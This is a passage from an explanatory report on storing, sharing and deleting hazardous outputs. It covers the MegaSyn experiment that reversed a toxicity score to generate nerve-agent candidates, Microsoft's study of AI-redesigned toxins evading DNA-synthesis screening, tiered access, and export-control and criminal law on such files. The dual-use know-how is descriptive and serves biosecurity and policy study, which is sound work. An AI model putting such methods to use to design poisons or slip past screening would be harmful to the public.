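Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new medicines, typically for rare diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes molecules, predicts how each would act in the body and normally gives lower scores to those that look toxic. In 2021, the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, invited the company to discuss how someone could misuse drug-discovery software, a possibility its scientists had never considered.

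Fabio Urbina, who ran the experiment, reversed the software's scoring so that toxic molecules ranked higher. He told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he started the program and went home. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although none were in the training data. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

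Nobody has checked those predictions in a laboratory. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, wrote that his team did not make or test any of the molecules, or look into whether a chemist could make the new ones. The team took the reappearance of VX as confirmation that the method worked and did not investigate further.

### What the team withheld and what it kept

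Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They left out the list and some details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before the team submitted it. The editor and reviewers then made further cuts. This took five months, after which the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

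The cuts probably did little to stop anyone from repeating the work, because the team had used public data and software similar to programs that anyone can download. In an interview that Ingram reproduces, Urbina estimated that someone with the right programming skills could build something similar in a weekend. The team wrote in its paper that it could easily erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them", a line quoted in the online discussion *it's about ethics in drug discovery*.

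The team kept the list of molecules. When Radiolab broadcast its programme in September 2022, the list was still on Urbina's computer, encrypted and disconnected from the internet. Radiolab described it as a reserve for an emergency, in case someone else designed the same molecules and began to make them.

In March 2022, officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council asked the team on a video call whether the list of molecules was locked away, and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, as he had refused scientists who asked. He thought chemists who saw the list would try to work out which molecules were easiest to make, and he did not want to be responsible for the result. The officials accepted his answer.

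Ekins had a reasonable case for not giving the list to a government, which has the chemists and laboratories to turn it into a weapon. He also could not have controlled where a copy went once he had handed it over. But a government also has the people who would have to treat victims and identify an unknown poison. Ekins had no committee to consult and no published criteria to apply. A later chief executive could reverse his decision, and if Urbina left the company or his computer failed, the list kept for emergencies might be gone when somebody needed it.

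The warning attracted attention even without the list. Ekins later spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and received a call from the FBI. In later slides, he nonetheless asked whether the warning should have been published at all. His own team had decided how to handle its data only after the file existed, and he recommended that researchers weigh the risks before starting such a project and plan how to share any data they release.

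### Would the list help anyone?

Several specialists thought the paper exaggerated the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that it was "a little bit too alarmist". She compared the list to the ingredients of a very elaborate cake, which only an exceptional chef with a full kitchen could bake. She said that scientists who have tried to make existing agents more harmful have very often failed.

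Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology made a similar argument in an interview for *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024). She said that even known chemical weapons are difficult to make and handle safely, and that new molecules are harder still because nobody has studied how they behave.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, added that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and that no model could reliably predict whether a molecule was practical to make. He also saw no reason for anyone to want a nerve agent deadlier than VX. Ekins had feared that doctors could neither diagnose nor cure poisoning by the new molecules, but von Csefalvay expected existing antidotes to work, since nerve agents attack the body in the same way. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* pointed out that the obstacles that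 stop AI from quickly delivering new medicines, such as unstable compounds and scarce raw materials, would also hold back new poisons.

Cédric Invernizzi, one of the paper's authors, works at the Spiez Laboratory, which co-organises the conference. He later co-authored a more measured assessment, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden et al., 2022), which called the experiment a wake-up call but noted that traditional agents would be easier to produce than new ones.

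Amateurs would probably get nowhere with 40,000 untested structures, as the critics argue. The list would be more useful to a state weapons programme, although such a programme already has other options. Kosal accepted that AI tools might lower the barriers for an "extremely motivated actor" of that kind. The critics' argument also depends on chemical expertise being scarce. A general-purpose model with relaxed safeguards might supply some of that expertise, which would make a stolen list more dangerous than in 2022.

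If the list is of little use to attackers, however, it probably wouldn't help defenders much either. A hospital could not stock treatments for 40,000 hypothetical poisons. In an emergency, investigators could analyse the actual substance, and the list would help only if it included that substance.

### Altered toxins and the screening of DNA orders

Microsoft's team had a clearer defensive purpose, which was to find out whether companies that make synthetic DNA would notice an order for a toxin that AI had redesigned. These companies screen orders for similarity to known hazards. An AI design tool can propose a protein that may act like a known toxin but has a different sequence, so screening software might not recognise it.

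The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that in a small first test, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann worked with the protein designer David Baker to generate alternative genetic codes for the poison ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, whose screening passed virtually all of them. The team took a paper on the test to a workshop in October 2023, where the US National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised them not to distribute it.

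They expanded the test into a confidential study called the Paraphrase Project. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published the results in *Science* two years later. The study went through four steps:

1. The team chose known proteins of concern and used AI tools to generate many variants of each.
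2. It converted the variants into DNA sequences and ran them through the screening software.
3. Separately, it used computer models to estimate which variants were most likely to be hazardous.
4. It compared the two sets of results, and tested again after the software's makers had updated it.

The team generated more than 75,000 variants, and the screening software did not consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. After the update, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reports.

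The near-total failure came from a small test on one toxin, while the 97% covers only the sequences that the team ranked as most dangerous in a much larger set of 75,000 variants. The two figures therefore do not show an improvement from almost nothing to 97%, and the remaining 3% does not mean that about 2,250 of the 75,000 variants still get through.

The team handled the flaw much as security researchers handle a new software vulnerability, an approach Horvitz says it borrowed from them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop and distribute a fix. It delayed publication until the fix was in wide use. Microsoft says the fix has been adopted globally, though it wouldn't help a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

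### What a computer study cannot show

The team did not make or test the proteins. A variant predicted to resemble ricin may fold into the wrong shape or do nothing. Some of the sequences that screening missed may therefore be harmless, and the true miss rate could be below 3%. It could also be higher, because the 97% figure excludes variants that the models ranked as less dangerous, and those may include a working toxin.

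Laboratory tests would have given a firmer answer, but successful tests would have produced new toxins, leaving the team with physical samples to guard as well as files. Ian Haydon of the Institute for Protein Design, where Baker works, told Hunter that a computer design cannot hurt anyone until somebody physically produces it. This is the main reason for concentrating on synthesis, which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call a "key choke point" in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

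The study also started from known toxins, and an update that recognises variants of ricin may not recognise a toxin unlike any found in nature. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, one of the study's co-authors, had told Hunter in 2024 that entirely new toxins were a more speculative but greater threat. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also considered it a significant challenge to predict which synthetic proteins might be dangerous in future.

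These limits affect how the data should be kept. The sequences are a good test of screening software even if many would not work as toxins, because the software has to assess a sequence before anyone makes it. A thief would have to make and test the sequences to find out which ones worked. The files are therefore probably more useful to a screening company than to a poisoner, a better balance than with the nerve agent list.

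### How tiered access works

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted to withhold more. *Science* accepted a compromise called tiered access, in which researchers must pass stricter vetting to obtain more dangerous material. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

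The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material and handles requests for it. It sorts data and code into several tiers by hazard. Microsoft describes the range of tiers in general terms, and the uses and risks in the table are inferences from its description.

| Material | Likely use to an approved researcher | Main risk if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
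| Low-risk summaries | Understanding the study and its results | Little beyond what the paper reveals |
| Sensitive technical data | Testing screening software on the same variants | Somebody could look for variants that a particular supplier misses |
| Critical software pipelines | Repeating the study, or extending it to other proteins | Somebody could generate new variants, including ones the updated software misses |

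The software is at the top because anyone who stole it could use it to produce more sequences. Screening companies can update their tools to recognise a leaked set of sequences, but not variants that nobody has generated yet.

Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved users sign a tailored agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum includes no such promise about what vetted users generate.

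The promise could make it difficult for recipients to share their own findings. Suppose a university team obtains the variants and finds that a widely used screening program still misses a group of them. The team could probably alert the program's maker with IBBIS's help. It would also want to publish eventually, but a useful paper might have to describe the missed sequences. If the team had used the pipeline to generate new variants, somebody would also have to decide which tier those belonged in. Microsoft does not explain in its account whether the restrictions extend to material that recipients create.

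IBBIS also took part in the research. Microsoft's list of contributors includes Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, alongside staff of DNA suppliers and screening firms such as Twist Bioscience and Aclid. An organisation that knows the data can judge requests for it better than an outsider, but it might find it awkward to approve a researcher who suspects the study was wrong. It would help if some members of the committee had no connection to the project.

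Microsoft pays for the system through an endowment meant to support storage and distribution permanently, but its description of the arrangement does not give the amount. Another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer continue, whereas there was no equivalent plan for the files on Urbina's computer.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risks subside, but Microsoft specifies no date or test for this. The obvious test would be whether screening software reliably catches the variants, so declassifying the material would be like publishing a software exploit after a patch. But release would be safe only once the slowest suppliers had updated their software too. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Hunter in 2024 that few if any countries made screening compulsory. He also warned that a harmful design published openly online is available worldwide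 from then on, so IBBIS could not reverse a mistaken release.

Microsoft's account does not include how many requests IBBIS has received, approved or refused. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the system works as intended. Approving nearly every applicant might mean the vetting is too weak, while approving almost none would mean the tiered system keeps the material effectively secret. Publishing yearly figures for requests, refusals and waiting times would not reveal anything hazardous.

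After interviewing more than 20 experts, Carter and Butchello concluded that managed access must balance security against equitable access. A researcher at a famous university can easily prove her identity and purpose, but someone with equally good reasons at a small institute in a country with few biosecurity specialists may have a harder time convincing a committee.

### Deletion, private storage and managed release

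The two teams used different methods, and neither chose deletion. The table compares all three options for a file of hazardous designs.

| | Delete the file | Keep it offline and share with nobody | Release it to vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Others can repeat the method, but cannot check the original results | The same, unless the holder changes its mind | Approved researchers can check the results and use the same data |
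| Defensive use | None, unless someone generates the file again | Depends on one holder being available and willing | Available to any defender the committee approves |
| Risk of theft | None, if every copy is gone | One main target, and vulnerable to an insider | Grows with each recipient |
| Cost | Almost nothing | One computer and somebody to look after it | Staff, expert reviewers and permanent funding |

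Deleting the nerve agent list looks like the better choice. The company could generate a similar list overnight, so it would have lost little that it might need in an emergency. Other scientists didn't need those particular molecules to confirm that the software could produce them. The main reason to keep the file is that investigators might one day ask whether a poison had come from it. The company could answer that by keeping only cryptographic fingerprints of the molecules, provided it had recorded every structure in the same standard format.

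Deletion only works if it removes every copy. The molecules came from a program on the company's own server, so someone would have had to delete any copies there and in its backups. An insider can still copy a privately stored file, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.

The case for managed release is stronger for the screening data. If every company tested its software on variants it had generated itself, nobody could compare the results, and a company could make its product look good by choosing easy variants. A shared set solves this problem only if it is preserved and the people who need it can get it. The cost is also easier to justify, because one fund can serve every company and university that tests screening software, whereas few drug companies the size of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could endow a permanent archive for one file.

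IBBIS could lower the risk of theft by letting researchers test their software on a secure computer without downloading the sequences, as Jassi Pannu's group proposed for hazardous biological data. A screening company would send its program to the data and receive a score. The company might object to handing over commercial software, and it would need to see at least some of the sequences its program missed to fix the program.

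In January 2024, Baker and the geneticist George Church proposed another safeguard, which would apply after a leak. DNA manufacturers would record every sequence they make. If somebody leaked a variant from the archive and an unknown customer ordered it, the record would show which company had made it and for whom. Wheeler cautioned that states could make their own DNA instead of ordering it. Because the record would include dangerous sequences, Baker and Church wanted it encrypted, with strict controls on who could read it.

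Most vetted users' files resemble the nerve agent list more than the screening data. The scientist at the hypothetical vaccine company has a protocol for an experiment her employer rejected. Nobody needs to reproduce it, and a model could write a similar one if the company changed its mind. She should delete it, including the copy on the shared drive, and ask the consultant to do the same. Managed release would make sense for a file that several organisations need in identical form, such as a standard set of test questions or a collection of sequences for checking a safeguard.

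Von Csefalvay, a critic of the nerve agent paper, argued that restrictions on drug-design software would hinder honest scientists without stopping a determined state. His objection is weaker against deletion, which takes a few minutes and prevents no research. It is stronger against managed release, because a committee that had to approve every request for ordinary drug-discovery data would slow work unrelated to weapons.

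### Publishing the score without the answers

AI developers face a similar decision when they test their own models on biology. They need evidence of whether a model is dangerous, and part of that evidence is the model's answers to hazardous questions. System cards can report a percentage score instead of those answers, as OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 does for its test on laboratory protocols.

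A percentage gives the public some information about the model's ability without giving an attacker anything to follow. But readers cannot use it to check whether the questions were realistic or the grading was fair. Readers of the nerve agent paper also had to trust the team's description of molecules they could not see, though the paper's reviewers had access to details of the method.

Developers could use tiered access to let outsiders check more. The public would get the scores and a description of the test, approved evaluators would get the questions and grading rules, and a few specialists would read the model's answers on a secure computer. Unlike the nerve agent list, these answers would be worth keeping for a while, because a later model might score differently and evaluators would want to know whether the model or the grading had changed. Once the developer retired the test, it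 would have much less reason to keep the answers.

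## Export control and criminal law on passing on hazardous files

Anyone who sends a hazardous file across a border by email or shared drive, or carries it on a laptop, may need a government licence, even if the AI developer's contract allows the transfer. A few criminal laws also punish people for passing on or keeping certain information, usually depending on what they knew or intended.

### When showing a file is an export

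Under export control, governments use licences to limit who abroad can obtain weapons and goods with military uses. The controls also cover information needed to make these items. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department administers separate rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

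The Commerce rules call the information they cover "technology". The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* explains that this means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It can be a blueprint, a manual, training or advice. Many transfers need no licence, because the requirement depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

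Sending technology out of the US in any manner is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US also counts, and is called a deemed export. According to BIS's *Export*, the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a release can happen. A scientist who shows a controlled protocol on a screen during a meeting could therefore export it to a foreign visitor's home country without sending anything abroad. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents and some others with protected status.

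A company that stores controlled technology on a foreign server may also be exporting it. The Commerce rules make an exception for unclassified files under end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard, as long as the company does not deliberately store them in certain countries. This exception gives a vetted user a more direct reason to encrypt saved outputs than most other laws do.

Published information is usually exempt from export controls, since a licence would not keep it from anyone. The *Published* section of the Code of Federal Regulations covers material on open websites, in public libraries and at open conferences. It also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign journal editor, intending the information to become public if the journal accepts it. The main exceptions are some encryption software and files for making guns. A related exemption covers the results of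 fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

These exemptions depend on whether a file is publicly available, regardless of how dangerous it is. A biologist may need a licence to email a protocol privately to one careful colleague abroad, but not after posting it on a public website. The exemptions therefore favour publication over the restricted sharing that biosecurity experts often recommend. A licence is required only for certain technology and destinations, so *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on the synthesis of horsepox virus, overstated the rule when it warned that even discussing unpublished US research with someone abroad requires one.

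### Intrusion software and the code it leaves out

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013, amid concern about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, its members added "intrusion software" entries to the group's control lists. The term, which covers many exploits, means software that is designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

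The entries cover the systems that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that the US rules exclude unpublished exploits and information about the discovery of a vulnerability. Exploits made for military operations may still fall under ITAR.

Security researchers objected that the original wording could require a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. In 2017, Wassenaar's members excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response from the controls. BIS adopted the change for the US in October 2021. The exclusion applies only if the exchange is meant to bring about a fix and the recipient is responsible for carrying it out or coordinating it. Eligible recipients can include software developers, network administrators,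 bug bounty organisers and incident response teams, but not researchers who are merely curious about the flaw.

The US also created a licence exception, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, which allows many other transfers of delivery tools and development notes. It has four main limits:

- it does not cover embargoed destinations, such as Iran;
- it excludes most government users in a wider group of countries, including China and Russia;
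- in some of those countries it also excludes private users, unless the transfer is for disclosure or incident response or the recipient belongs to a favoured category, such as banks, insurers and civil hospitals;
- it does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

A model's raw output often contains code together with an explanation of how the code works and what else the model tried. Because export control distinguishes an exploit from the technology for developing one, the explanation may count as controlled technology when the code does not. If Dana, the tester in the hypothetical hospital case, sent a client abroad only the finished exploit, she would be less likely to need a licence than if she sent the whole transcript, even though an attacker would often prefer the exploit.

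Leaving exploits out of export control is practical because defenders send samples of malicious code between countries every day. Requiring a licence for each sample would slow defenders more than it would slow criminals, who would not apply for one. But this exclusion means that export control does little to govern onward sharing of the most immediately usable kind of hazardous output.

### The licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper

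At least one government has applied export controls to a scientific paper. After the dispute over whether journals should publish Ron Fouchier's work on the H5N1 virus, the Dutch government decided that he needed an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science* in the US. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block publication but had no other legal means of reviewing the paper.

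The Dutch government relied on a 2009 EU regulation whose control list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. The regulation also covered the technology needed to develop or produce listed items, and emailing such technology outside the EU was an export. The government told parliament that transferring detailed information about the virus therefore needed a licence. A researcher who transferred it without one risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

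UNODA (2021) records that Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. The Dutch government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts and granted the licence on 27 April 2012. The minister's letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cited the US biosecurity board's favourable advice. Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, nevertheless challenged the licence requirement, first with the government and then in court.

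The regulation exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. His lawyer argued that the methods were already well known and that the team wanted only to understand how the virus spreads. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, sets out why the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013:

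- The study went beyond known methods by identifying and describing the particular genetic changes that mattered. The willingness of *Science* to publish it was further evidence that it was new.
- Making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the research was not basic. Scientists could not decide for themselves whether their own work qualified, because that would weaken the state's duty under a UN resolution to stop the spread of biological weapons.

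CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would need licences too. But in the summer of 2015, the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the lower court's ruling on procedural grounds (accounts give the date as 18 June, 22 June or 15 July). Erasmus had applied for and received a licence, so it had no remaining legal interest in the case, and the lower court should not have ruled on it. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence.

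The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that researchers were generally thought to still need a licence. Anyone who disagreed would have to go to court before applying, which could delay a paper for years. He also noted that the courts had not dealt with a paper in a Dutch journal that anyone could read online. He thought it would be "a bit ridiculous" to need a licence for a conference talk or an email, though the regulation did cover email.

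The question would be easier to answer today for an American in Fouchier's position, because the US definition of "published" expressly includes manuscripts submitted to a journal. The EU replaced its export control regulation in 2021 but kept exemptions for public-domain information and basic research.

Enemark complained that the government could only refuse a licence or allow full publication. He proposed a third option, a permit to send the findings to a list of named scientists. This resembles the tiered access that Microsoft's team later arranged for its toxin data. But he also wanted the findings to go to the diplomatic representatives of every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which would give the method to more than 180 governments and barely restrict its release.

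### The same rules for a protocol that a model wrote

The scientist at the hypothetical vaccine company, who emailed a model-written protocol to a consultant, could face the same questions as Fouchier. If the virus is on the control list and the consultant is abroad, she may have exported technology for producing it. Under the Haarlem court's reasoning, she would have trouble claiming the EU's research exemption, because her company wanted to know whether its vaccine would keep working. That reasoning has had no legal force since the appeal, but it is the fullest a Dutch court has given. The US exemptions would not help her either, because she never intended to publish.

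The public-domain exemption is harder to apply. The protocol is probably exempt if the model repeated a method from a published paper, but it may not be if the model combined scattered findings into something new. She may be unable to tell which the model did, and checking could require a specialist to search the literature. Enemark similarly argued that when a scientific paper brings together pieces of information, it saves readers time and reduces the skill they need, even if each piece is already public.

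Errors in the protocol could affect whether it is controlled. Controlled technology has to be necessary for developing or producing the virus, and instructions that would not work arguably are not. But she cannot find out whether they work without doing the experiment her company rejected as too dangerous, so it would be safer to assume that a detailed protocol for a listed pathogen needs a licence.

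Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that AI-generated information can fall under both the Commerce rules and ITAR, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, not who produced it. It argues against a general "published" exemption because a model can produce information found in no single source, and because an answer to one customer is not publication, even if anybody can use the model. The Law Reform Institute tested the argument on publicly available models from four US developers, using ordinary questions and without trying to defeat any safeguards. With an ITAR specialist's help, it found that every model produced information in at least one category that ITAR would probably control. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test is better evidence of the legal problem than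 of how dangerous the answers were.

The law does not clearly identify who exports such an answer. A Just Security article concludes that it is usually the developer, which decides who can use the model and can block its responses. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could owe a penalty even if a user tricked the model. When a vetted user emails the answer to somebody else, the more obvious exporter for that transfer is the user or their employer, because they decide where the answer goes.

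Classifying a document can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A public chatbot cannot reliably determine either. Developers running trusted-access programmes have more information because they already check applicants' identities, but a check at enrolment does not show who will receive the files later. For developers' own foreign staff who use unreleased models, Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. These plans combine logs, staff screening, training, audits and restrictions on digital and physical access. A vetted laboratory could adopt a similar plan for its saved protocols.

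Neither US agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security's article appeared. Commerce's most prominent action since then concerned access to models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that on 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national. Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic has since returned its Fable line to general sale.

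Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that the June order had a sound legal basis, because a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's source code or weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Mayer Brown, the law firm behind the Mondaq article, pointed to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over such access.

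The case for regulating individual outputs is stronger here because the user plainly receives the answer, so it doesn't depend on whether access counts as a release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the Harvard essay discusses, suggested that an answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Commerce did not mention individual outputs in its order or specify which controlled items they might help someone make. Vetted users therefore have no official guidance on how to comply, even though a plausible legal theory covers their files.

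### Criminal laws that turn on intent or possession

Export rules apply to transfers between countries or to foreign nationals. Criminal law can also apply when a file stays in one country. Four examples of such laws differ widely in what a prosecutor has to prove.

Section 842(p) of the US federal criminal code, enacted in 1999, makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the sender intends somebody to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, so it could apply to a pathogen protocol or a synthesis route, but it doesn't cover an ordinary software exploit.

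The statute has no special defence for researchers, but they rarely need one because the prosecution must prove intent or knowledge. The vaccine scientist would commit no offence by emailing her protocol to a consultant she believed to be honest, even if she had been careless about checking him. Carelessness is the more likely failing among vetted users, and the statute does not cover it.

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record, possess or view online information of a kind likely to be useful to someone preparing or committing terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In 2009, the House of Lords held in *R v G and R v J* that the defendant must know he has the document and know what kind of information it contains, but need not have a terrorist purpose. The information must be of a kind that gives practical help and calls for an explanation, which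 excludes everyday material such as a train timetable.

A defendant can rely on a "reasonable excuse", which since 2019 has expressly included academic research and journalism. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. A company scientist might not count as an academic, but the listed excuses are only examples, and work on an approved vaccine project should be a good excuse. A scientist who needed a protocol for a project in March may find it harder to explain why it is still on her home computer three years later, so a British user has a legal reason to delete it, or at least to record why she kept it. The same law could cover some exploits, since the Act's definition of terrorism includes serious disruption of an electronic system for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

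Germany's law on hacking tools, section 202c of its criminal code, dates from 2007. It applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or passing on a computer program whose purpose is to commit that offence. The maximum sentence is two years. Security testers feared that the law would criminalise their ordinary tools. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear their complaints but interpreted the law narrowly. Under its reading, the program must have a criminal purpose, not just be useful for a crime, and a tester who obtains malicious code for an authorised test does not intend to prepare an offence.

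The prompt, the client's authorisation and the record of the test would probably be the best evidence of the purpose of code that a model wrote, so a German tester has good reason to keep them after deleting the exploit. In 2024, the justice ministry proposed amending the related offences to protect researchers who access a system to find and report a flaw. The existing law also creates an unusual incentive to delete. Someone who planned a crime can escape punishment by voluntarily abandoning it, averting the danger that others will carry it out, and destroying the tool or handing it to the authorities.

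The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers the broadest subject matter of the four. It classes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it, and it can come from a private citizen. Under the Act's wording, a model's answer could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

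Under the US Atomic Energy Act, passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the US or to give a foreign nation an advantage can lead to life imprisonment. If the sender only has reason to believe that the disclosure will have such an effect, the maximum is ten years. The Act has no general exemption for research. A legitimate researcher can seek government authorisation, show that the government has declassified the material, or argue that she neither intended such an effect nor had reason to believe the disclosure would have one.

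The government tried to enforce this principle in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Six months later another newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeal court could rule. The courts have therefore never settled whether the First Amendment lets the government restrict such information when a private person works it out independently.

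Morland combined public sources by hand, roughly as a model does. If a vetted user unexpectedly received a detailed answer about weapon design, the Act would give her reason not to forward it to anyone, including the developer's support staff. She would do better to report that the answer exists, without attaching it, and ask the Department of Energy what to do with her copy.

### What frontier-AI laws add

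Newer laws on advanced AI add little to these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state. The law mentions outputs mainly to exclude from catastrophic risk any information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Developers must report a theft of model weights if it leads to death or injury. The theft of a saved protocol would matter under the law only if it contributed to catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Even then, it would be the developer who had to report it.

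The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should assess chemical, biological and cyber risks. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering outputs and limiting access to vetted users, and it has detailed security goals for model weights, but it contains no rules for how a customer should store, delete or forward an answer. Both documents focus on the developer, which makes sense for models with millions of users but leaves out the small group who receive the most hazardous outputs.

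### An exploit for a colleague abroad

Dana now works in the US and has found an unpatched flaw in the hospital's appointments software. She has three files: the exploit, the model's explanation of how to develop it, and a tool that delivers the exploit to many computers and then controls them. None of the files is public or was made for military use. The table shows how the US cybersecurity rules would treat each file, assuming she has no reason to suspect misuse and the recipient is not under sanctions.

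| Recipient | Exploit | Explanation | Delivery tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's maintainer in Germany, to fix the flaw | No licence | No licence; the disclosure exclusion applies | No licence, under ACE |
| A private tester in Germany with no role in the fix | No licence | No licence, under ACE | No licence, under ACE |
| An independent private tester in China with no role in the fix | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
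| A civil hospital in China | No licence | No licence, under ACE | No licence, under ACE |
| A Chinese government agency | No licence | Licence needed, unless the agency is helping to fix the flaw | Licence needed |
| Anyone in Iran | Probably needs a licence under the wider embargo | Probably needs a licence under the wider embargo | Licence needed |

She is most likely to write to her German colleague, the tester, and US export rules let her send him everything. If he works in the US, showing him the explanation or the source code is a deemed export, but ACE would normally cover that too. She could also run the delivery tool from her own server in the US instead of sending it, which BIS does not treat as an export. Many commercial testing tools fall under older encryption rules, so she would have to check those rules before sending one.

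German law applies to the recipient once he obtains the exploit. He should be safe under section 202c if he wants it for an authorised test, and an email stating that purpose would help him prove it. If he worked in London, he might need a reasonable excuse for keeping it. Dana must also check her contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, would not let her firm give a client raw output, even where the export rules allowed it.

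Before she sends any of the three files, she should ask whether he needs them. BIS does not control a message that names the vulnerable product or warns its owners, so she could warn him, without a licence, to switch off the affected feature.

If she sends the exploit, US rules require her to keep her export records, including correspondence, for five years. An email with the code attached may be one of those records, so she might have to keep a copy of the exploit long after the flaw is patched. She could avoid this by emailing a link to a restricted folder and keeping a separate note of what she shared and why. She would still keep the email for five years, but she could delete the code once the maintainer no longer needed it.
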